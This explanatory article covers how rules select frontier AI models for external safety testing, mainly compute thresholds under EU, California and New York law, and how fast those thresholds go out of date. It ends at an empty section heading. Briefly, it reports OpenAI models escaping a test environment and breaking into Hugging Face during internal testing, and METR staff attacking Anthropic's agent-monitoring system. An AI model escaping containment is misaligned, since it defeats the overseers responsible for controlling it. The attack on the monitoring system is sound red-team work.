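# Choosing which AI models get external testing: compute thresholds, capability triggers and deployment scale

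## What does a rule for choosing models to test have to decide?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, usually test them for dangerous abilities before release. Some also allow external testing, which is evaluation by a government institute, non-profit or contractor independent of the developer. External testers try to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into a company network on its own, or mislead the people supervising it. There are too few qualified testers to examine every model in depth. A triage rule determines which models get external testing and how deeply they are tested. Its trigger is the measurable condition that brings it into effect, such as a certain amount of computation used in training.

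The argument for external testing is about incentives. Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that a developer relying on its own tests both designs them and judges the results, and that EU law already requires independent assessment of products as ordinary as boilers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the technical reports developers publish with new models, and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations they cited were internal. The same few outside organisations recur across developers.

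### What testers do

Developers usually give testers access to a version of the model, often an unreleased one, through an interface, and the testers send it inputs and study its outputs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have taken this form. The testers ask the model hard questions, give it tasks such as attacking a simulated network, and look for ways around its safeguards. Much of the labour goes into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the model to show its full ability. Without thorough elicitation, a low score reveals little about what a determined user could get the model to do. This is one reason developers often give the US government's testing centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, a practice that NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding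 Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that testers can have to a model. Black-box access lets them see only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal values and train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model's internal workings.

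Since March 2026 a few testers have also worked inside the companies. One person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues call such visits embedded assessments. The heads of both companies have since promised to host more of them. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) already see tension over what the testers may publish, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

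The two best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it.

### Why testing is scarce

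An evaluation needs people who understand both the risk being tested and the models. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, lists suitable qualifications, such as a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, or three years of work in the field. Someone qualified to judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen is seldom qualified to judge its attack on a network, so one team can rarely evaluate every risk.

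Testing also needs time. The Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Charnock and colleagues note in their study of access that outside testers had only about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find only the obvious problems. Access was no better by summer 2026, when some of the testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had days instead of weeks, and researchers often shared a single interface with usage caps that they quickly hit.

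Developers mostly decide how much access external testers get. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

Standard tests are fairly cheap, but tests hard enough for the strongest models can cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks at $40,000, or roughly $4,400 a model. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece for a harder version of one cybersecurity test. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

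*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, used as the unit of training compute. The median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date is still 14 to 16 new ones a year.

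A team that tested one model at a time for one kind of risk, spending 20 business days on each, could test about twelve models a year. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation. Testing 15 models for all four would occupy about five teams for a year. Five teams is possible, but this rough estimate leaves out every update and modified copy, and it assumes that releases arrive at even intervals.

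### The parts of a triage rule

A triage rule has to specify what counts as a new model, because developers build models in stages, and each kind of training can produce something with new abilities. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and often images or sound, from an enormous collection of data. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable assistant or agent using example answers, human ratings and practice on tasks that a computer can score. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original run. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights (the numbers that make it up) or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities with relatively little compute.

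Kalkar and colleagues hold that a finding applies only to the version the testers examined, and that an updated version needs review and reassessment. Applied literally, this rule would give testers more work than they could handle. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper on access, would have testers assess minor updates with black-box access and little extra information. They also note that a developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation, so that the version on sale differs from the version being tested.

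A rule can select particular uses of a model for testing, rather than the model itself. A company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. Their argument is persuasive for harms that arise from a particular use, but weaker for abilities such as finding software flaws, which the model has wherever it is used. Most rules in force or under discussion for the largest models start from the model or its developer.

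Next comes the thing to measure. Four families of trigger dominate the debate:

- Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, and its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins.
- Comparison with an earlier model, the reference model, spares testers from repeating old work and points them to what is new.
- Capability tests come closest to measuring the dangerous ability itself.
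- Scale of deployment, usually the number of users, shows how far a harm could spread, whether or not the model is unusually capable.

Some laws also use the developer's size as a criterion. California's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

All four are proxies for risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes judging such definitions by how clear they are and how well they track risk, resist circumvention and allow for change. These criteria conflict. A count of operations is clear but tracks risk loosely, whereas a test of virology skill tracks one risk closely but its method is open to much dispute.

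The rule also has to set a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three options for compute. A threshold above the current frontier catches only models whose abilities are hard to predict, one at the frontier may come too late for some dangerous models, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden developers needlessly. In March 2025 that document placed 10^26 FLOP above the frontier, but by April Kumar and Manning were citing estimates that two public models had already passed it. Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly, including the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the number of models covered each year steadier, but a model can then fall below it without having become any safer.

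How early a rule can require testing depends on when developers can measure whatever triggers it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, calls this determination time. Developers can estimate compute before training and measure capabilities once there is a model to test, but they learn about real-world impact only after release. A rule triggered by user numbers therefore cannot require testing before release. Even testing at release may be too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that a badly behaved model can do harm while it is still in training. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by having signatories run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which they may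 define by time, compute or stage of development, as well as a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

Who applies the rule matters as much as its wording. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer applies it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists as considerations how close the model is to a capability threshold, where the developer will deploy it, what expertise the company has in-house and which risks are of concern. When the law sets the criteria but leaves companies to judge whether they meet them, many may conclude that they do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites experience in New York as a warning of this, and favours measures that outsiders can check. To check, outsiders also need to be able to read the rule. In September 2026 the White House had not yet published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according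 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Finally, the rule must specify what happens when a model meets the trigger, which is often left vague in the debate. The result may be an outside test, an internal assessment, a review of documents or a public disclosure. Signatories of the Code of Practice must bring in independent evaluators as part of the full assessment, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to commission a yearly independent audit, which checks the company's compliance and need not involve a fresh test of each model. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates an official status for independent evaluators but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, does not require developers to hire one.

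### The two errors

A triage rule can go wrong by selecting a model that did not warrant external testing, or by failing to select one that did, which is called a missed model. If testers examine a dangerous model and fail to find the danger, that is an error in the test rather than in the rule. A model warranted testing if there was a fair chance beforehand of finding something serious, even if the test found nothing.

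Failing to test a model that needs it can do much more harm than testing one that doesn't. An unnecessary test takes weeks of experts' time and some of the developer's staff, and it may delay a release, but these losses are predictable and limited. Missing a model may do no harm, if the model is harmless or the developer's own tests catch the problem. But it may also let a model that can help with a serious attack reach the public, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

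Unnecessary tests are also more visible than missed models. Developers complain about unnecessary tests, but nobody notices a missed model until something goes wrong or someone happens to test it later. Whoever administers the rule will therefore hear much more about excessive testing, and may raise the threshold for that reason alone.

This imbalance would justify setting a low threshold and testing many models if testers were plentiful. When they are few, each unnecessary test takes a team away from another model for a month, or shortens every evaluation to the few days that testers already complain about. A rule that selects too many models can therefore cause the kind of misses that a low threshold is meant to prevent.

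## How does a training-compute threshold select models?

A compute threshold selects every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). It is the most common trigger in laws on advanced AI. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Developers calculate the total themselves, largely from figures they settle before training begins. Crossing the threshold does not directly trigger an external test under any of these laws. In the EU, several steps come between the two, one of them voluntary. In California and New York, crossing the threshold gives the developer duties to plan, disclose and report.

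### Estimating the compute

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model first makes a prediction, and each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works back through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

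C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula appears in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the AI Act.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

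6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used nearly as much data for DeepSeek-V3, 14.8 trillion tokens, but only 37 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token:

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the threshold, so DeepSeek could have tripled the training run and still stayed just below it.

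The result depends heavily on the choice of P. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its 671 billion parameters. The Commission offers the formula for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters. Applying that formula to DeepSeek-V3 would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The Commission's more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Parameters that aren't used in a pass add no operations, so the lower figure is correct.

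A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak achieved in practice. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

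The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run. The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments and research that only added to the staff's knowledge. If they distil the new model from a larger one, they can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

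Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that only pre-training compute should count. They note that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to pre-training compute (14% in the largest case they knew of). Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a total that included fine-tuning would need constant revision. But they acknowledge that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Their percentages date from 2024, and the case for ignoring later training weakens as developers use more compute for it.

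Estimates made before training are necessarily rough, and the Commission accepts a margin of error of 30%. A developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. The error matters only for models near the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error equals little more than two months of growth.

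Outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute when its developer publishes no figures. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists reported figures for Llama and DeepSeek-V3, which match the calculations above, and estimates by the research group Epoch AI for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
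|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 (estimate) | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 (estimate) | Yes | No |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was well above the European line and below the American one.

### How the EU classifies a model

The EU uses two compute figures for general-purpose models, which carry very different duties. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is a rule of thumb from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Above it, the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language, images or video as general-purpose. Its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider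 does not have to test the model for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-V3 falls into this group. Providers of free and open-source models in the group are also exempt from most of the documentation duties.

The requirement for safety testing starts at 10^25 FLOP, the only compute threshold in the Act itself. Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes, unless someone rebuts it, that any model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The threshold remains the same after the 2026 amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July. The Commission can change the threshold and must do so when it no longer reflects the state of the art.

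Providers are expected to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the hardware in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks under Article 52. The notification should state the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method. A provider whose estimate falls short must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, because later training could push it over the threshold.

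A large training run can take months, so a tester who received this early notice at the start could hire specialists, prepare new tests and arrange access with the developer before the model was finished. But the notice goes to the Commission, and the Act does not require anyone to pass it on to outside testers.

A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, usually by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the standard rises every year as those models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. The provider of a model slightly above the threshold therefore has an increasingly strong argument that its model is far from the frontier. It has to support the argument with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission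 also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

The procedure discourages weak challenges. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider also cannot cite its safeguards as grounds, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing the risk, and a model that needs them still belongs in the class. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

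The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission has said in its published answers on the Act that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

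In practice, the Commission can bring a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP under the safety duties only by designating it. High-impact capabilities are legally enough to put a model in the class, whatever its compute, but the Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have matched the best models without its developer having to report it.

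The Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's *Article 52* page does not link to such a list, and its published answers on general-purpose models do not name any designated model. Reports of designations in 2026 remain unconfirmed.

### From classification to an outside test

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 gives its provider four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and intrusion. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols, use state-of-the-art tools and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But the article lets the provider do all of this with its own staff. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refers to "internal or independent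 external testing".

The requirement to use outside testers, with its exceptions, comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. For companies that sign the Code, the Commission focuses on checking that they follow it, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on external evaluators. That chapter matters only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk class, and many signatories are small, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many models will get an outside test. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

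Companies that do not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that used no outside evaluators would therefore be expected to explain why, but it could argue that its internal tests were adequate.

Llama 3.1 405B shows that a model can far exceed the compute threshold without having to be tested externally. Its training compute was nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. But Meta released it in July 2024, and the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. Article 55 will then require Meta to evaluate the model, but Meta can do this itself because it never accepted the Code's rule on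 outside evaluators.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, demand changes, order a model off the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore have a model tested externally without the developer's consent. But crossing the compute threshold does not automatically trigger an evaluation, and the Commission has to choose which models to evaluate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Commission took its first formal step under the new powers on 24 August, when its AI Office sent written questions to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

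The shortage of testers also affects enforcement. In its guidelines, the Commission promised to take into account that external evaluators were "still developing" as a field and might at first use inconsistent methods. This concession is reasonable, but it gives companies some room to treat a superficial external test as sufficient.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a test took place. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code's publication rules as weak. Signatories have to publish summaries of their safety reports only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission receives fuller documents, so it can check what an outside evaluator did, but the public often cannot.

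### The American thresholds

The United States had a federal compute threshold before the EU's took effect. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about these training runs, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of their own red-teaming (attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour). The order did not require them to allow external testing. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

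California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 figure and, like the EU, counts later training as well as the original run. Its most extensive duties apply to large developers, identified by revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also summarize their risk assessment publicly and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. Rahman notes that the law bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

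SB 53 requires companies to disclose external testing, and a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The disclosure may still have some effect, since customers, journalists and investors can compare developers, and a company may not want to be the only one to report no independent testing. That pressure would weaken if several large developers stopped using outside evaluators, because no single company would stand out.

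New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's approach, but the final version, as amended in 2026, follows it closely. Starting in January 2027, the act requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also lets developers decide whether to use outside testers.

The higher American threshold makes sense for laws aimed at a handful of companies. Because those laws impose weaker duties, a lower threshold would be less burdensome there than in Europe. But lowering the threshold would not by itself produce more external tests. If California adopted the EU's figure, more models would come with a public statement about outside evaluation, while the number actually evaluated could stay the same.

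### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, which are regular patterns linking training compute to a model's prediction errors. More compute tends to reduce those errors, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. People are also likely to use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures matter more. Each of these steps is only a tendency, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

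The stronger arguments for a compute threshold are practical. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. Experts can settle a dispute about a model's compute by checking hardware records, whereas they may disagree for weeks about whether its advice would really help someone make a weapon. When a company rents its chips, the cloud provider's records can also confirm how much compute the company used without revealing the model's design. This check is weaker for companies that own their data centres, as several of the largest developers do.

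A compute threshold also gives early notice, because a developer knows how much compute training will use before there is a model to test. Several months' warning could help testers who are short of time more than a better measure that arrives the week before release.

Heim and Koessler also consider the threshold fairly difficult to evade. If a company uses less compute to stay below the threshold but keeps the same design and training method, its model will usually be less capable and so pose less of the risk the rule is meant to address. They treat better algorithms as gradual progress in the field rather than as evasion. The argument is weaker for distillation, which lets a developer get some of the benefit of a large training run without counting that run's compute.

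Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares universities and small companies and places the burden of testing on developers that can afford it. How well it does this depends on the price of computing. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the 5.6 million chip-hours in the earlier calculation would cost about $11 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Most university laboratories could not afford that, but a well-funded start-up could. Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing to bring more small developers above any fixed threshold.

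For these reasons they recommend compute as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should alert the regulator and oblige the company to study the model's risks. Closer examination, including tests of the model's capabilities, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided they could lift any that proved unnecessary. Many of the usual objections to compute do not rule out this limited use. A filter can send some harmless models on for closer examination without doing much damage, as long as that examination is cheap and quick.

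If every model above the compute threshold had to have a full external evaluation, testers would spend time on models that didn't need one. A low threshold would take up much less of their time if crossing it led only to a notification and a capability screen (a quick, inexpensive test to decide whether a model needs fuller evaluation). How low the threshold can sensibly be therefore depends on what happens to the models above it.

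Heim and Koessler accept that other measures track risk better. They discuss direct estimates of risk, capability tests and effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for improvements in algorithms. All three are harder to measure, and the first two are available too late to serve as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used.

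It is unclear which way the threshold should move over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. But regulators might have reason to raise it if they learn that models just above it pose little danger, or if cheaper hardware brings in companies that cannot afford to comply. The right level also depends on society's defences, since a model that could help an attacker this year may be less of a threat once its targets have fixed their weaknesses.

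## How well does training compute predict which models are dangerous?

A compute threshold is useful only if most dangerous models fall above it and most harmless ones fall below it. This requires compute to predict ability, and ability to predict danger. Most of the measurements are of how well compute predicts ability.

Among models of the same generation, training compute is fairly closely linked to benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this link while estimating the compute of models whose developers had published no figures. Its researchers fitted curves relating compute to benchmark scores, then hid the known compute of one model at a time and inferred it from the scores. On average they were off by a factor of 2.2. For Llama 3.1 405B they inferred 2.6×10^25 FLOP, about a third too low but still above the EU threshold of 10^25. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B they inferred 1.5×10^25, also above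 the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which is below it. Errors of this size make compute a poor guide to capability near the threshold, though they hardly matter when comparing a model at 10^23 with one at 10^25.

The link between training compute and capability weakens over time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as the company's GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because methods and data improved.

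### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers usually express this progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct way to measure it. The method groups models of similar ability, picks out those that used less compute than any earlier model in the group, and fits a line through them if there are at least three. The paper's main estimate, a sixfold fall each year, comes instead from a statistical model that relates compute, ability and time.

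Other estimates differ widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16× as the median of its trend lines, and 60× when the author weights them by judgement. MIRI favours strict limits on AI development. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply only about 2.2×.

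Anson Ho reviewed most of these figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold fall each year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Epoch has not adopted his estimate as an official figure.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed threshold loses a factor of ten in 1/log₁₀(g) years:

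| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted | 60× | 7 months |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, about three years ago. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take 3.7×10^23 now. If it falls tenfold each year, the same ability would take 10^22, which is below the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

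There are good reasons to doubt the higher rates. Developers publish so little about training compute that a trend line may be based on only three or four models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that comparison implies a more than 200-million-fold improvement in efficiency. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates the apparent gains. Ho accepts a criticism that growth could be up to nine times slower than one of his papers estimated. On the other hand, most of the estimates largely omit improvements in post-training, which account for much of the recent progress.

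Ho thinks that better data, including data generated by stronger models, explains a large part of the gains. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the stronger model first, so a compute threshold is better at catching the first model with a dangerous ability than later models trained with less compute.

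Larger training runs may explain another part. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, the paper attributes 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If most innovations also help more at larger scales, developers with small budgets benefit less from them, and the threshold goes out of date more slowly than the headline rates imply. But no experiment in the study went beyond 10^18 FLOP. Ho also points out that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger training runs.

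### How capable models can stay below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos identified four gaps in training-compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Three involve reusing existing models. A developer can fine-tune a model, build parts of one into a new model, or expand a smaller model into a larger one. In each case the new training run may be small even though the finished model benefits from a lot of earlier computation. How serious these gaps are depends on which computation the developer has to count. President Biden's 2023 order did not say whether fine-tuning counted, whereas the EU's cumulative total includes it.

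The fourth gap is inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. A model can reason at length before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one, without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately takes only 10^24 in one that can work on the problem for longer. Measured gains are smaller but still large enough to matter. Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with roughly ten times the compute. With a gain of that size, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an older one trained with 10^25.

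Developers can trade training compute for inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold, at the same performance, takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. More inference can also make up for less training, so a user with a large budget may get much more out of a modestly trained model than its training compute suggests. The cost of inference limits this gap to some extent. If dangerous results require very heavy inference, only people with access to large clusters may be able to get them (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

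According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-4.5 was released about six months earlier, so a rule that ranked the two by training compute would have put the older model first for external testing.

Compute also predicts danger less well across different kinds of model. ESM3, a protein model, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of the specialised data it takes in and produces. The threshold came from experience with large language models, and there is little reason to expect biological models to become dangerous at the same amount of compute.

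### Training spread over small clusters

A training run of more than 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold wherever the chips are, but a regulator may never learn about it if the developer uses distributed training, in which many small clusters work together over the internet.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated this in May 2026. In the simulation, a well-funded developer uses no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the size above which a proposed international agreement would require registration. The developer links these clusters over connections no faster than consumer broadband and has up to two years, while the authorities look for signs of the operation. The simulation estimates how much useful training the hardware would deliver after losses from slow communication and from copies of the model drifting apart. It then deducts more because small clusters cannot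 hold the large models that would make best use of so much computation.

Under these conditions, the hardware for a training run would cost $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at 10^25 and $3.8 billion at 10^26. At 10^25, spreading the work out costs about three times as much as using one cluster. The largest runs would also produce weaker models than their compute suggests. The 10^26 run would produce a model only about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

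These figures extrapolate far beyond published experiments. The largest published run using the relevant methods took 4.8×10^23 FLOP. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while the simulation uses up to 250 times as many. Rahman assumes, generously, that the developer never runs short of good training data. He is otherwise cautious and generally assumes that the methods work less well at untested scales. He considers it a robust finding that distributed training can exceed the thresholds, but regards the exact results above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

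The simulation is more relevant to a future ban on large training runs than to current laws, because its hypothetical developer is hiding from a register of clusters that neither the EU nor California has. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's rules and the earlier American order both relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer could therefore evade such rules by reporting a false figure, without breaking up its data centre. Rahman recommends a register of chips, support for whistleblowers, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters. He adds that the extra cost makes distributed training unattractive to companies for now.

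### Models above the threshold but far from the frontier

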